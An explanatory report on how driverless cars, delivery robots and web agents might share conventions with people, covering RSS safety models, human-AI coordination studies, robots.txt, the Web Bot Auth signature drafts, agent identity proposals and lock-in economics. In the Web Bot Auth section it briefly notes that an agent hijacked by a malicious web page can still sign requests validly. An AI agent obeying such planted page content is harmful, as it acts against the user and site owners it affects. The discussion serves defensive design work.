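Another IEEE standard, IEEE 2846, published in 2022, covers part of this problem. It lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard a car in front might brake or how quickly its driver will respond, but it doesn't set values for them. Manufacturers who use the standard have to consider the same assumptions, and a regulator can compare the values they choose.

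Cars from two makers can follow the same formula and still drive differently. At 72 km/h with a gap of 30 metres, a car using the values in the first row of the table has to brake, while a car using the second row can carry on. A driver behind them would see the first car slow down for no obvious reason. Even with identical values, the formula sets only a minimum gap, so one maker's cars could keep 45 metres from the car ahead and another's 80. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as less about how to drive safely than about breaking safety down into conditions that can be checked. The approach can rule out dangerous driving, but a pedestrian also wants to know which of the safe options the car will choose.

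### Why trained agents may lack human conventions

Engineers write formulas by hand, but much of a modern machine's behaviour comes from training, which may not teach it human conventions. In self-play, an agent learns by playing a game with copies of itself. This worked very well for Go, where a human opponent's mistake only helps the agent. But in a cooperative game, an agent that expects its partner to act as it would can do badly when the partner is a person.

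Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both score 20 points for every soup.

The researchers compared an agent trained through self-play, one trained within a population of other agents, and one trained with a simple model of human play. They built this model from recordings of people playing together, about 16 games for each of five kitchens. Each of sixty people then played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Overall, its advantage over each of them was statistically significant (p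 = 0.01 against self-play, and below 0.01 against the population).

In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the first two agents usually expected both cooks to go round clockwise, or both anticlockwise, for any given part of the task. People had no such fixed preference, so they and the agent collided repeatedly until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues also cite agents that had learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, a code no human player would guess.

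The agents' disadvantage was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' behaviour during the game and adapted to it. A pedestrian who meets a driverless car once has no time to do that.

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). In their example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair of agents trained through self-play will settle on one of the nine, but a separately trained pair will probably settle on a different one. Agents from different pairs would match one time in nine, averaging about 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever, which is an example of Schelling's idea of an option that stands out. Other-Play leads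 agents to it by shuffling interchangeable options during training, so that they can't rely on arbitrary labels. In Hanabi, agents trained this way scored better with unfamiliar agents and, in a small preliminary test, with people.

Other-Play cannot teach a driverless car that the British drive on the left, because left and right are interchangeable and shuffling them doesn't show which one people use. An agent can learn an arbitrary convention only from the people who follow it or from someone who tells it.

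Later researchers trained agents with more varied partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh taught an agent to cope with several deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25. Ordinary self-play produced a convention that suited only about half the situations where the choice mattered.

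People's habits can also be inefficient. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, even though this takes many extra moves. An agent spoiled the player's plan after training with a range of partners that all aimed for the highest score.

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that agents might pick up more human-like habits if they had to work in many different kitchens. In 2025, Jha and colleagues found that self-play across many kitchens did help an agent work with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues showed in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) that this training is not enough to prevent private conventions. Agents they trained this way still differed in whether they went clockwise or anticlockwise round the ring. In a simpler game, where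 two agents had to meet at one of two goals, Jha's method scored about half as much as Zhang and Liang's new one when both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar.

The new method varies both kitchens and partners. An agent trains with six others, each saved at an early, middle and late stage of its training. It also learns to predict what will happen next, which depends partly on what its partner does. Zhang and colleagues asked 73 people to play with this agent and five rivals in two kitchens. Although four of the rivals had trained in those kitchens and the new agent had not, it scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating partner.

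That agent had learned to work out what its partner was doing and adapt. It had not learned human conventions, since its training partners were all software. Adapting to a partner is useful for a household robot, which will see the same people every day, but less so for a car that has a few seconds with each pedestrian. Players in Overcooked also share a score, while a driver and a pedestrian may both want to go first.

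Private conventions are probably a smaller risk for machines that learn from human examples. Carmakers can train cars on recordings of ordinary driving, and the language models behind most web agents are first trained on human writing. The risk grows if makers then refine those machines mainly in simulations with other machines.

### Eye contact, gestures and local custom

Opponents of this view argue that people coordinate partly by means that machines lack. Drivers wave pedestrians across, and most pedestrians in the study that ISO cites looked for the driver's face. A driverless car that slows down for a hesitant pedestrian cannot wave, so the two may wait for each other. Machines also have to understand people's gestures. Respondents to the British government's call for evidence listed understanding hand signals among the marks of a good driver.

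Supporters can reply that pedestrians rely heavily on how a vehicle moves, and that a driverless car can copy that movement. It can slow early and stop well short of the crossing, which makes its intention fairly clear without a wave. It also has indicators, brake lights and a horn, whose meanings people already know. A robot without a face can also move so that people can tell where it is going.

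Local custom is harder to copy because it sometimes contradicts the official rules. The Highway Code tells drivers to flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, but many British drivers flash them to mean "after you". A driverless car should follow the Code under the first draft principle, but under the fifth it should also behave in ways that others understand, and a driver who sees it flash may well pull out in front of it. The car can avoid the problem by never flashing to give way, but it would then lose a signal that human drivers find useful.

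Where custom and law agree, makers can learn the habits of each place from local data, as the British draft and the proposed UN guidance encourage. A car would then leave different gaps in Naples and Oslo, as local drivers do. This helps residents more than visitors, who would still have to adjust as they do to human traffic. The approach also requires enough recorded driving from each place, which a large maker can collect more easily than a small one.

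## The view that identity and accountability matter more than uniform behaviour

Supporters of the third view think a stranger can tolerate a car, robot or web agent that behaves in its own way, provided the stranger can find out who operates it, what it had permission to do, and how to object or undo the result. They want machines to have something similar to number plates. Drivers in Naples and Oslo leave different gaps between cars, but cars in both cities carry plates. A plate doesn't show how a car will move, but a witness who notes it can help the police find the owner and the insurer afterwards.

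The owner of the small booking site might well agree. If an agent books a room for the wrong week, the owner wants to know which company runs the agent, whether a real customer authorised the booking, and whether cancelling will lead to a payment dispute. It hardly matters to the owner whether the agent filled in the form in two seconds or two minutes. The owner could not learn any of this from rules about how agents should move around a page.

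Accountability also covers situations that nobody foresaw. No standards committee would have thought of a rule against several Coco robots rerouting at once onto the same stretch of pavement in Chicago. A company that has to pay for such errors has a reason to prevent them, and it can choose the method that suits its machines. Makers would only have to agree on how to identify themselves.

This incentive is stronger the more often people can trace the operator. Suppose an agent's rapid requests cost a small site £200 a week in extra hosting, and the operator could prevent this by slowing the agent down, at a cost of £50 a week. If the site's owner traces the operator and recovers the money in one week out of five, the operator pays an average of £40 a week and saves money by doing nothing. If the owner succeeds in one week out of two, the operator pays an average of £100 a week, and slowing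 the agent down is cheaper.

On the street, accountability often comes too late to prevent harm. Virginia's 2017 law on delivery robots, the first of its kind in an American state, requires each robot to carry a plate with its owner's name, contact details and a unique number. The plate only helps someone who wants to complain afterwards. In West Hollywood, it was clear which company ran the robot that collided with Mark Chaney's scooter, but that did not prevent the collision. Accountability is weaker still for near misses, because someone who jumps out of the way unhurt usually has nothing to claim for, so the operator pays nothing. The view is a better fit for the web, where a site can cancel a booking and most mistakes cost money instead of causing injuries.

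### What robots.txt can and cannot do

Website owners have asked automated visitors to follow rules since 1994, when the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt because badly written crawlers were overloading servers. Each site would publish a plain text file at a fixed location, and crawlers would read it before fetching anything else. Robots.txt was a de facto standard for 28 years, until the IETF published a formal version, RFC 9309, in September 2022.

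A booking site might publish this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Allow: /rooms/
Disallow: /
```

The asterisk stands for every crawler without a group of its own, and in the first group the site's owner asks those crawlers to stay out of the checkout pages. ExampleBot follows only its own group, which lets it fetch pages under /rooms/ and nothing else. A page such as /rooms/12 matches both of ExampleBot's rules. Under RFC 9309 the rule with the longer match applies, so ExampleBot may fetch the page. If a site has no such file, crawlers may fetch anything. If a server error prevents them from reading the file, they must assume the whole site is off limits.

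Robots.txt depends on the goodwill of bots. Nottingham (2026) points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that a site can use the file to state its preferences but not to enforce them. RFC 9309 is also written for crawlers, so there is some doubt about whether an agent that visits a single page for a single person should read the file at all.

The names in the file are easy to forge. A program gives its name in a line of text called the User-Agent header, and whoever writes the program decides what that line contains. A ticket-hoarding script can use the name ExampleBot or that of an ordinary Chrome browser. If the site responds by blocking the name ExampleBot, it also blocks the real ExampleBot, which wasn't involved.

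Many sites therefore identify visitors by IP address, the number that shows where a request came from. This works badly for small operators, who often rent shared addresses from cloud companies. They may be blocked for what other users of an address did, and they lose any reputation they have built when they change addresses.

The IETF's AI Preferences group is working on an extension to robots.txt, the file that covers which pages a crawler may fetch. The extension would let sites state preferences about what AI companies do with a page afterwards, such as training a model on it or using it to generate answers. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) notes in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that these preferences could become legally binding in some jurisdictions. They would still depend on crawlers being honest, because stating a preference doesn't identify the crawlers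 that read it.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature to the request, which is much harder to forge than a name. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the main draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their method has five steps:

1. The operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The private key produces signatures. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't produce one.
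2. The operator publishes the public key in a key directory, usually a small file at a standard location on its own domain.
3. The agent signs its request. The signature must cover the domain of the site it is visiting (or the full address of the page) and the address of the key directory. It also covers the time of signing, an expiry time and a label that identifies the key.
4. The site reads the directory's address from the request, fetches the directory or uses a stored copy, and finds the key with the matching label. It then checks the signature and the expiry time.
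5. The site decides what to do. It can admit, slow down, block or simply log everything that arrives under that directory address.

The expiry time limits how long someone else could reuse a copied signature. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours, and the signature in their example lasts 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours. A signature that covers only the site's domain works for any request to that site until it expires. Someone who copied such a signature from a request to view a room could attach it to a request to cancel a booking. Operators can prevent this by also signing the page address and the type of request, but the draft does not require this.

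The signature doesn't cover what the agent typed into a form either, unless the operator adds a separate digest of the content. A signed booking therefore may not prove which dates the agent asked for, which the owner would want to establish in a dispute.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows only that someone who holds a key published at a certain address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it gives no information about who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

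A site can often work out the operator from what it already knows about the domain. If the key directory is at the standard location, its address includes a domain, and whoever runs that domain is responsible for the keys. If the owner of the booking site knows that the domain belongs to a large travel company, a valid signature makes it hard for anyone to pose as that company without stealing its key. If the domain is unfamiliar, the owner learns only that today's visitor holds a key from the same domain as yesterday's.

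An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. Being recognised gives operators a reason to protect a good reputation, but those willing to start again have little to lose.

A signature also does not show that an agent is behaving well or that its user consented to what it is doing. An agent that has misread its instructions or been hijacked by a malicious web page can still sign its requests validly, and so can a thief with a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but sites keep accepting it until they refresh their stored copies, and the draft gives the operator no way to warn them sooner.

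### A working group that disagrees about its purpose

The IETF set up a working group for these standards on 23 October 2025 (*WG Action*, 2025). Its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, covers crawlers for search and AI training, web archivers, link checkers and AI agents that act for users. It excludes authenticating the user, tracking bots' reputations, defining a vocabulary for what bots intend to do, and distinguishing non-participating bots from people. Of the three things a stranger might want to know, the group deals only with who operates the agent, not with what the user permitted or how to undo it.

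Within two weeks the group was arguing about whether it was solving the right problem. According to the minutes of its November 2025 meeting in Montréal, from the IETF (2025), several participants asked it to define the problem before discussing solutions. The chairs dropped the detailed proposals from the agenda, and one of them, David Schinazi, acknowledged that many in the room disagreed with the charter. Nottingham later sorted the possible uses by how much identification they need and how controversial they are:

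| What a site wants to do | Must it know who runs the bot? | Is this disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit excessive traffic | No | Hardly |
| Decide which bots get in | Yes, if it keeps lists of named bots | Yes |
| Show bots different content | Usually | Probably, if the bot's operator hasn't agreed |
| Check how bots behave | Not necessarily | No |
| Separate bots from people in visitor statistics | No | No |

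The least controversial uses of identification mostly don't require a real-world identity. A site owner who only wants to avoid overload can slow down any visitor that sends too many requests, whoever it is. Alissa Cooper made a similar point in Montréal when she called identity a poor proxy for good behaviour. This weakens the case for using identification to manage traffic, but not to settle disputes, where the owner needs someone to contact.

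The group has missed the deadlines in its charter. In April 2026 it was due to send the IETF's steering group finished specifications for authentication and for conveying further information about bots, with operational guidance to follow in August. It adopted the main draft only on 1 September, according to the history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). No newer version seems to have replaced that draft by early December, and it expires on 5 March 2027.

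A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposes a file in which an operator describes who it is, what its agent is for and how fast the agent is likely to send requests. In June, this was still a proposal from individuals. A site could compare an agent's behaviour with what its operator had promised and cite any discrepancy in a complaint.

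### Permission, limits and a way to undo

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as each Boeing 747 has its own. People dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where a system can have a large effect, for example when it makes payments or contacts people.

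An identifier for each instance would help investigators more than a company's signature would. If one company runs a million agents, its signature narrows the search only to the company, while an instance ID points to the session that went wrong. Someone still has to keep records linking each ID to its session, and a dishonest operator could refuse to do so or falsify them.

Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, puts more weight on the action than on the agent. Loosemore is a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital and wrote the briefing for the leaders of public services and established businesses. It recommends that a service check every request with serious consequences in this order:

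- Does the request carry the operator's valid digital signature?
- Did the person permit this exact action, and is the permission still in force?
- Does the action stay within the service's own limits, such as a spending cap, and has the person confirmed anything unusual or irreversible?

If all the answers are yes, the service acts and sends the person a receipt, which they can use to see, stop or challenge the agent's action. Otherwise it refuses and gives a reason.

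An agent with permission to spend up to £200 on a hotel room might request a non-refundable one at £180. The signature is valid and the price is within the limit, but the hotel asks the customer to confirm because the booking is irreversible. If someone has hijacked the agent, the customer can refuse. These checks limit the damage a badly behaved agent can do, even when its identity is valid.

Loosemore expects many agents to arrive without any signature. An agent working inside a person's own browser or phone may look exactly like that person, because the service receives the same cookies, account details and device signals. A rule that bars unsigned agents cannot keep out software that a service mistakes for a customer. Spending caps, fresh confirmations and receipts still work, because the service applies them to the action regardless of who or what performs it.

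This is probably the most useful part of the proposal for bystanders, and it depends least on identifying anyone. It also requires more from the site. A bank already has spending limits and a disputes team, but the owner of a small booking site may have neither. Loosemore says early payment schemes show how signed permissions might work, but is unsure whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing.

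Accountability for each action also does little to limit the number of actions. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. Real residents could have authorised every one of those objections, and the municipality would still have had to process them all.

When several customers share one agent, its signature identifies too large a group. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how servers see the intermediary but not the person behind it. Suppose 10,000 people use the same travel agent software and one of them uses it to hoard rooms. If a site receives only the company's signature, its operator must either tolerate the hoarder or block the other 9,999 people too.

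Cloudflare's answer in November 2026 was a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a scrambled version of data, so the site can recognise a returning account without seeing the name on it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a new coalition is also taking agent identity to the IETF, although its members have not been named publicly.

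The IETF also held an exploratory session on delegation and traceability that month, at its 127th meeting in San Francisco. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent exceeds its budget for a trip, people need to know which companies were involved, what authority each had and what each did. This is harder to trace when agents create other agents to do part of a job.

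In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the American standards agency, published a concept paper on identifying and authorising software agents, mainly those that work within organisations. This is a simpler case to start with, because a company can issue credentials to its own agents and log what they do, while the owner of a booking site has no such control over other people's agents.

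### Gatekeepers and small operators

Sites that can reliably recognise bots can also refuse all but a few. EFF accepts that AI bots can strain websites and sometimes knock them offline, and it supports the working group's effort to prevent this. But it objects to signatures because sites could use them to block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. If sites admitted only bots on an approved list, researchers, archivists and start-ups might be unable to afford access, and people with disabilities could lose tools that read or operate pages for them.

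The companies that run the web's infrastructure have a commercial interest in this. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) offers site owners tools to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. It reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare's network is now automated. Cloudflare employees helped write the signature and companion drafts, with people from Google and Amazon. That doesn't make the drafts bad, and engineers at such companies know the problem well. But if most sites leave the checking to one intermediary, its default settings could determine which new agents can work at all.

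Nottingham thinks signatures could favour either established companies or small operators. Pressure to authenticate might make it harder to launch a new bot, but a small operator that rents its IP addresses could keep its reputation when it moves to new ones, because its signature would move with it. At the Montréal meeting, Daniel Gillmor worried that signatures would create a fast lane for well-resourced providers. This probably depends more on how sites treat unfamiliar signatures than on the signatures themselves, since creating a key takes little effort but building a reputation can take years.

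### Is signing really voluntary?

Some visitors have good reasons not to identify themselves. Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, using a bot to see the prices an anonymous shopper would see. Requiring the bot to identify itself would make the shop less accountable to the public, because the shop could then show it different prices.

Defenders of Web Bot Auth reply that the draft lets operators choose whether to sign and sites choose how to respond. Meunier and Major add that sites can infer nothing about a visitor from a missing signature, not even whether it is automated, and that the draft gives them no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently.

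That may not remain true if signing becomes common. Suppose a site receives 1,000 automated visits, all unsigned, half well behaved and half abusive. If operators start signing 400 of the well-behaved visits, the unsigned ones consist of 100 good visits and 500 abusive ones, and the chance that an unsigned visit is well behaved falls from 50% to 17%. A site that used to let unsigned visitors in might now block them, including the price checker. Signing would still be voluntary, but the operators who signed would put pressure on the rest to do the same.

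The pressure on agents to sign their requests is limited because people's browsers don't sign theirs either. A site that refused every unsigned request would turn away its customers, so it must first work out which visitors are software. Agents will keep anonymous access as long as they are hard to tell from people. Honest bots that make no effort to look human are the most likely to lose it.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to reduce this conflict. Sites could separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit how often a bot visits, without tying any request to a particular sender. The working group scheduled 40 minutes each for this proposal and the signature draft at its July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026). An anonymous scheme might suit reading public pages, where sites mostly worry about overload. It suits bookings and payments less well, because a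 site's owner may later need to find someone responsible.

### The person behind the agent

Identifying an agent can also reveal a good deal about its user. Flanagan compares a record of somebody visiting several airline websites with a record of somebody telling an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodated a medical condition and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Each site learns more about the user when the agent passes on more of its instructions to prove its authority.

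A signature from a large company reveals little about who is using an agent, since it could be any of the company's customers. Someone who runs an agent from a personal domain is more exposed, because the key identifies one person. In August 2026 Meunier and Major prohibited keys tied to a specific individual. Their September version only describes the risk that such keys could be used to expose or track someone. Under the softer wording, individuals can run their own signed agents but have to weigh the loss of privacy themselves.

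The same problem is worse with identifiers for individual users. If an account had the same hashed identifier on every site, a pharmacy and an employer could compare records and find that they had dealt with the same person, even if neither knew the person's name. A different identifier for each site would prevent that comparison and still let each site block an abusive account. Sites could still match people by other details, such as a delivery address.

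Flanagan replies to part of this concern by arguing that a service can check that an agent is authorised to take an action without knowing who authorised it. A hotel could accept proof that the agent may spend £200 and take the payment without learning who set the limit. For most bookings the hotel will want a guest's name anyway, but a site that sells a digital ticket or answers a question need not ask for one.

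Number plates offer a compromise between anonymity and accountability. Anyone can note the number, but only people with a legal reason, such as the police or an insurer, can find out whose car it is. Agents could carry similar identifiers, but someone would have to keep the register and decide when to reveal an owner. For cars, this is usually a government agency. The web has no equivalent, and if a few infrastructure companies kept the register, they would gain much of the power over access that the EFF fears.

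## The view that agreement should wait

Supporters of waiting would delay a register of agents, common lamps and rules of conduct because they expect machines to change faster than conventions can. Robots.txt, for example, suits the crawlers of 1994 better than today's web agents. A register drawn up this year would likewise have to fit the agents now in use.

Early rules tend to reflect what machines can't yet do. Suppose regulators required driverless cars to stop whenever someone stood within a metre of the kerb. That rule would suit a car that can't tell someone waiting to cross from someone waiting for a friend. Later cars might be able to tell the difference, but they would still have to stop for both, and pedestrians would by then expect them to.

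Supporters of waiting also worry about who would write the rules. Committees need people with time and expertise, and large companies can best afford to send them, as they did for the Web Bot Auth drafts. Start-ups that don't exist yet can't take part. Conventions can also develop before formal rules do, as when carmakers settled on red brake lights before American law required them.

All of this matters much more if lock-in is likely, and economists have studied how it comes about.

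### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. At first people use both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it. An event as small as a dog running into the road could decide which side that is. The example comes from *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an early version of the model Arthur published in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

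The model depends on increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it. For example, the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* points out that a railway gains more from a track gauge if more of the railways it connects to use the same gauge.

Suppose makers of delivery robots choose, one after another, between two sounds that could mean "I am about to move". Half the makers prefer sound A and half prefer sound B, and they arrive in random order. Each maker's payoff has two parts:

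- 10 for the sound it prefers, or 7.5 for the other one;
- 1 more for every earlier maker that chose the same sound.

The first maker chooses the option it prefers, say A. If the next maker prefers B, it chooses B, which gives it 10 points against 8.5 for A. A maker that prefers B still does slightly better with B when A leads by two, but when A leads by three it gets half a point more from A and chooses A. From then on every maker chooses A, whatever its taste, so the lead keeps growing.

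Each new maker is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over the other sound by one, until one sound leads by three. Each sound starts with a 50% chance of winning, and the contest takes nine makers on average. If the first maker prefers A, A's chance rises to 67%. If the second does too, it rises to 83%.

People can also settle on the worse option. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, discusses another of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B. Everyone chooses A, and each choice makes A more attractive to the next person. But B would have improved faster, and on one reading of the example, everyone would have been better off with B once there were more than thirty adopters.

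A regulator who wanted to keep sound B in use would have to act early. A subsidy of just over half a point is enough to keep the makers that prefer B on their own sound when A leads by three, but the subsidy must exceed 17.5 points when A leads by twenty. Arthur adds that subsidies for the trailing option are hard to get right, because small ones have no effect and large ones can drive out the leader.

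Lock-in is not inevitable, even in theory. If the benefit of having more users levels off, both options can survive. Arthur mentions two kinds of cotton-spinning machine that shared the market until the 1920s, because manufacturers had access to different qualities of cotton.

The model also assumes that nobody changes a choice once they have made it. Robot makers can, since a software update can replace a sound overnight. The assumption is closer to true for the people who have learned what the old sound means.

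### Why everyone may stay with a worse convention

Makers may fail to switch to a better convention even when all of them would gain from it. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that companies with the same preferences will all switch if each knows what the others want, but may not if they are unsure what the others want.

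Suppose two makers each get 10 a year from an old sound, and would each get 12 from a better one if both used it. If only one switches, it gets 4 and the other gets 7. The other does better by following, because it would then get 12 instead of 7, so a maker that knows this can safely go first.

Now suppose each maker thinks there is only a 70% chance that the other would follow, since the other may have costs that outsiders can't see. Switching first is worth 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.6 on average, which is less than the 10 from keeping the old sound. Both makers therefore keep it, even though each would have followed if the other had switched.

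Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Talking solves the problem if all the companies would gain from switching, because each can announce that it is willing to switch. But if one company would lose, talking can make the inertia worse, because that company's objections may discourage the others from starting a change that it would otherwise have had to join.

Their model covers companies, which are few enough to meet in a room. The people who have learned the old sound can't meet that way, and all of them would need to hear about the change before the new sound became useful.

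### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made famous among economists. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent about six years improving his typewriter and rearranged the keys to stop the metal bars that carried the letters from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and made the final changes to the layout.

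At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Other companies were developing typewriters without the bars that jammed, and some of these had a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without these bars began to offer QWERTY as well, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

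David gives three causes of QWERTY's dominance. First, a typist's skills had to match the employer's machine. Second, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful, and each new machine made the typists' skills more useful. Third, touch typists could not easily retrain, whereas makers could change a keyboard cheaply, so makers adopted the layout typists already knew. A robot company would have the same reason to copy a rival's signal if the public were already used to it.

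David believed that the industry had settled on the wrong system. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a rival layout in 1932, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied that there was almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, defended David and Arthur, and pointed out that studies Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cited had found Dvorak 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. Gains of that size may still not justify switching. If retraining took 100 hours, a typist who became 6.2% faster would need about 1,700 hours of typing to make up that time, and one who became 2.3% faster would need about 4,400.

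In their later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three situations that people often call lock-in:

- **Harmless:** the choice could have gone either way, and nobody is worse off. The direction of clock hands is probably an example. Arthur mentions a clock of 1433 in Florence cathedral whose hands turned anticlockwise.
- **Regrettable:** the choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
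- **Avoidable:** people knew, or could have found out, that a better option was feasible, and still didn't get it.

They count only avoidable lock-in as a market failure, and say nobody has convincingly documented a case. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes supporting laboratory experiments, in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no cases of people staying with an inferior product.

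This reply to supporters of waiting is weaker than it may seem, because they mostly fear choices that are sensible when made but regretted later. A carmaker that fits a sensible lamp today and wishes in five years that it hadn't has made no mistake by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard. But if the carmaker can foresee that it will know much more in five years, waiting is one way to avoid the regret.

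Liebowitz and Margolis also show that an early lead can disappear quickly. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines, which could record for longer, arrived in 1977 and outsold Betamax within months. By mid-1979 they were outselling it by more than two to one.

However, the companies behind VHS and Betamax expected to profit if their format won, so they had a reason to spend money promoting it. Nobody owns the habit of slowing down early before a crossing, so a company that persuaded every other maker to adopt a better habit would pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit.

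### When does waiting pay?

Suppose makers could adopt a convention today that would be worth 10 a year to the public for ten years, or 100 in total. They could instead wait three years, during which the public would get no benefit. After year 3, there is a 40% chance that someone knows of a better convention, worth 15 a year. If no one does, the makers adopt the original one.

Waiting is then worth 7 × (0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10) = 84. It loses 30 over the three years without a convention, and the chance of a better one recovers only 14 of that.

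The result changes if the makers can expect more progress. With a 60% chance of a convention worth 20 a year, waiting gives 7 × (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10) = 112, more than 100. Waiting is better if the chance of that improvement is above 43%. For the smaller improvement, to 15 a year, the chance would have to be above 86%.

So far, the makers cannot change a convention once they have fixed it. Suppose instead that they can fix one today and switch later at a one-off cost of *c*. If the possible improvement is to 20 a year, the first three years bring 30. The last seven bring 70 if nothing better turns up and 140 − *c* if it does. On average, the total is:

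30 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × (140 − *c*) = 142 − 0.6*c*

This formula holds only when *c* is below 70, since otherwise switching costs at least as much as it gains.

| | 40% chance of 15 a year | 60% chance of 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fix now, never switch | 100 | 100 |
| Wait three years | 84 | 112 |
| Fix now, can switch for 20 | 106 | 130 |
| Fix now, can switch for 50 | 100 | 112 |
| Fix now, can switch for 60 | 100 | 106 |

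Waiting is never the best choice in the left-hand column, and in the right-hand column it is best only if switching costs more than 50. The case for waiting therefore depends at least as much on how hard a convention is to change as on how fast machines improve.

However, people and machines may develop informal habits during the three years. If those habits were worth 5 a year, waiting would give 127 in the right-hand column and would be the best choice whenever the loss from switching exceeded 25. In the left-hand column it would give 99, almost as much as fixing a convention permanently.

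Switching is probably easy for the label that a web agent sends with its requests, because sites can accept the old and new versions side by side for a while. A signal like a turquoise lamp is probably harder to change, because it is a physical part that drivers and pedestrians have to learn. Switching also gets harder as a convention spreads, since a signal on fifty robots in one city is easier to drop than one on every robot in the country. A small trial can therefore provide some of the benefits of an early convention without much risk of lock-in.

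### Conventions that nobody decided on

Whether useful habits will form while makers wait is partly a question of theory. In 1993 the economist Peyton Young showed how a convention can take hold among people who know little about each other. In his model, people repeatedly play a coordination game with changing partners. Each person looks at a sample of what others have done recently and chooses the best response, but occasionally makes a mistake.

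As Bokrantz explains in an essay on the model, the mistakes prevent the group from settling permanently on a convention. But if mistakes are rare, one convention will typically prevail almost all the time in the long run.

Suppose two people who meet in a station corridor each gain 2 if both keep right, 1 if both keep left, and nothing if they get in each other's way. Each has seen ten recent encounters. In a crowd that keeps left, a person will switch after seeing four people out of ten keep right, since 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1. In a crowd that keeps right, a person will switch only after seeing seven out of ten keep left. If each person has a 1% chance of keeping to the wrong side by mistake, the three extra mistakes needed make a change from right to left very roughly a million times rarer than a change from left to right.

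The long run can take years to arrive, though. Four mistakes in a sample of ten would happen only about twice in a million samples, so a crowd that began by keeping left might do so for years. In games with two options like this one, the convention that lasts is the safer choice for someone who is unsure what the other person will do, which is not always the best choice. Pedestrians and driverless cars might settle on a habit where pedestrians wait for the car to stop completely before crossing, even if both would save time by moving earlier.

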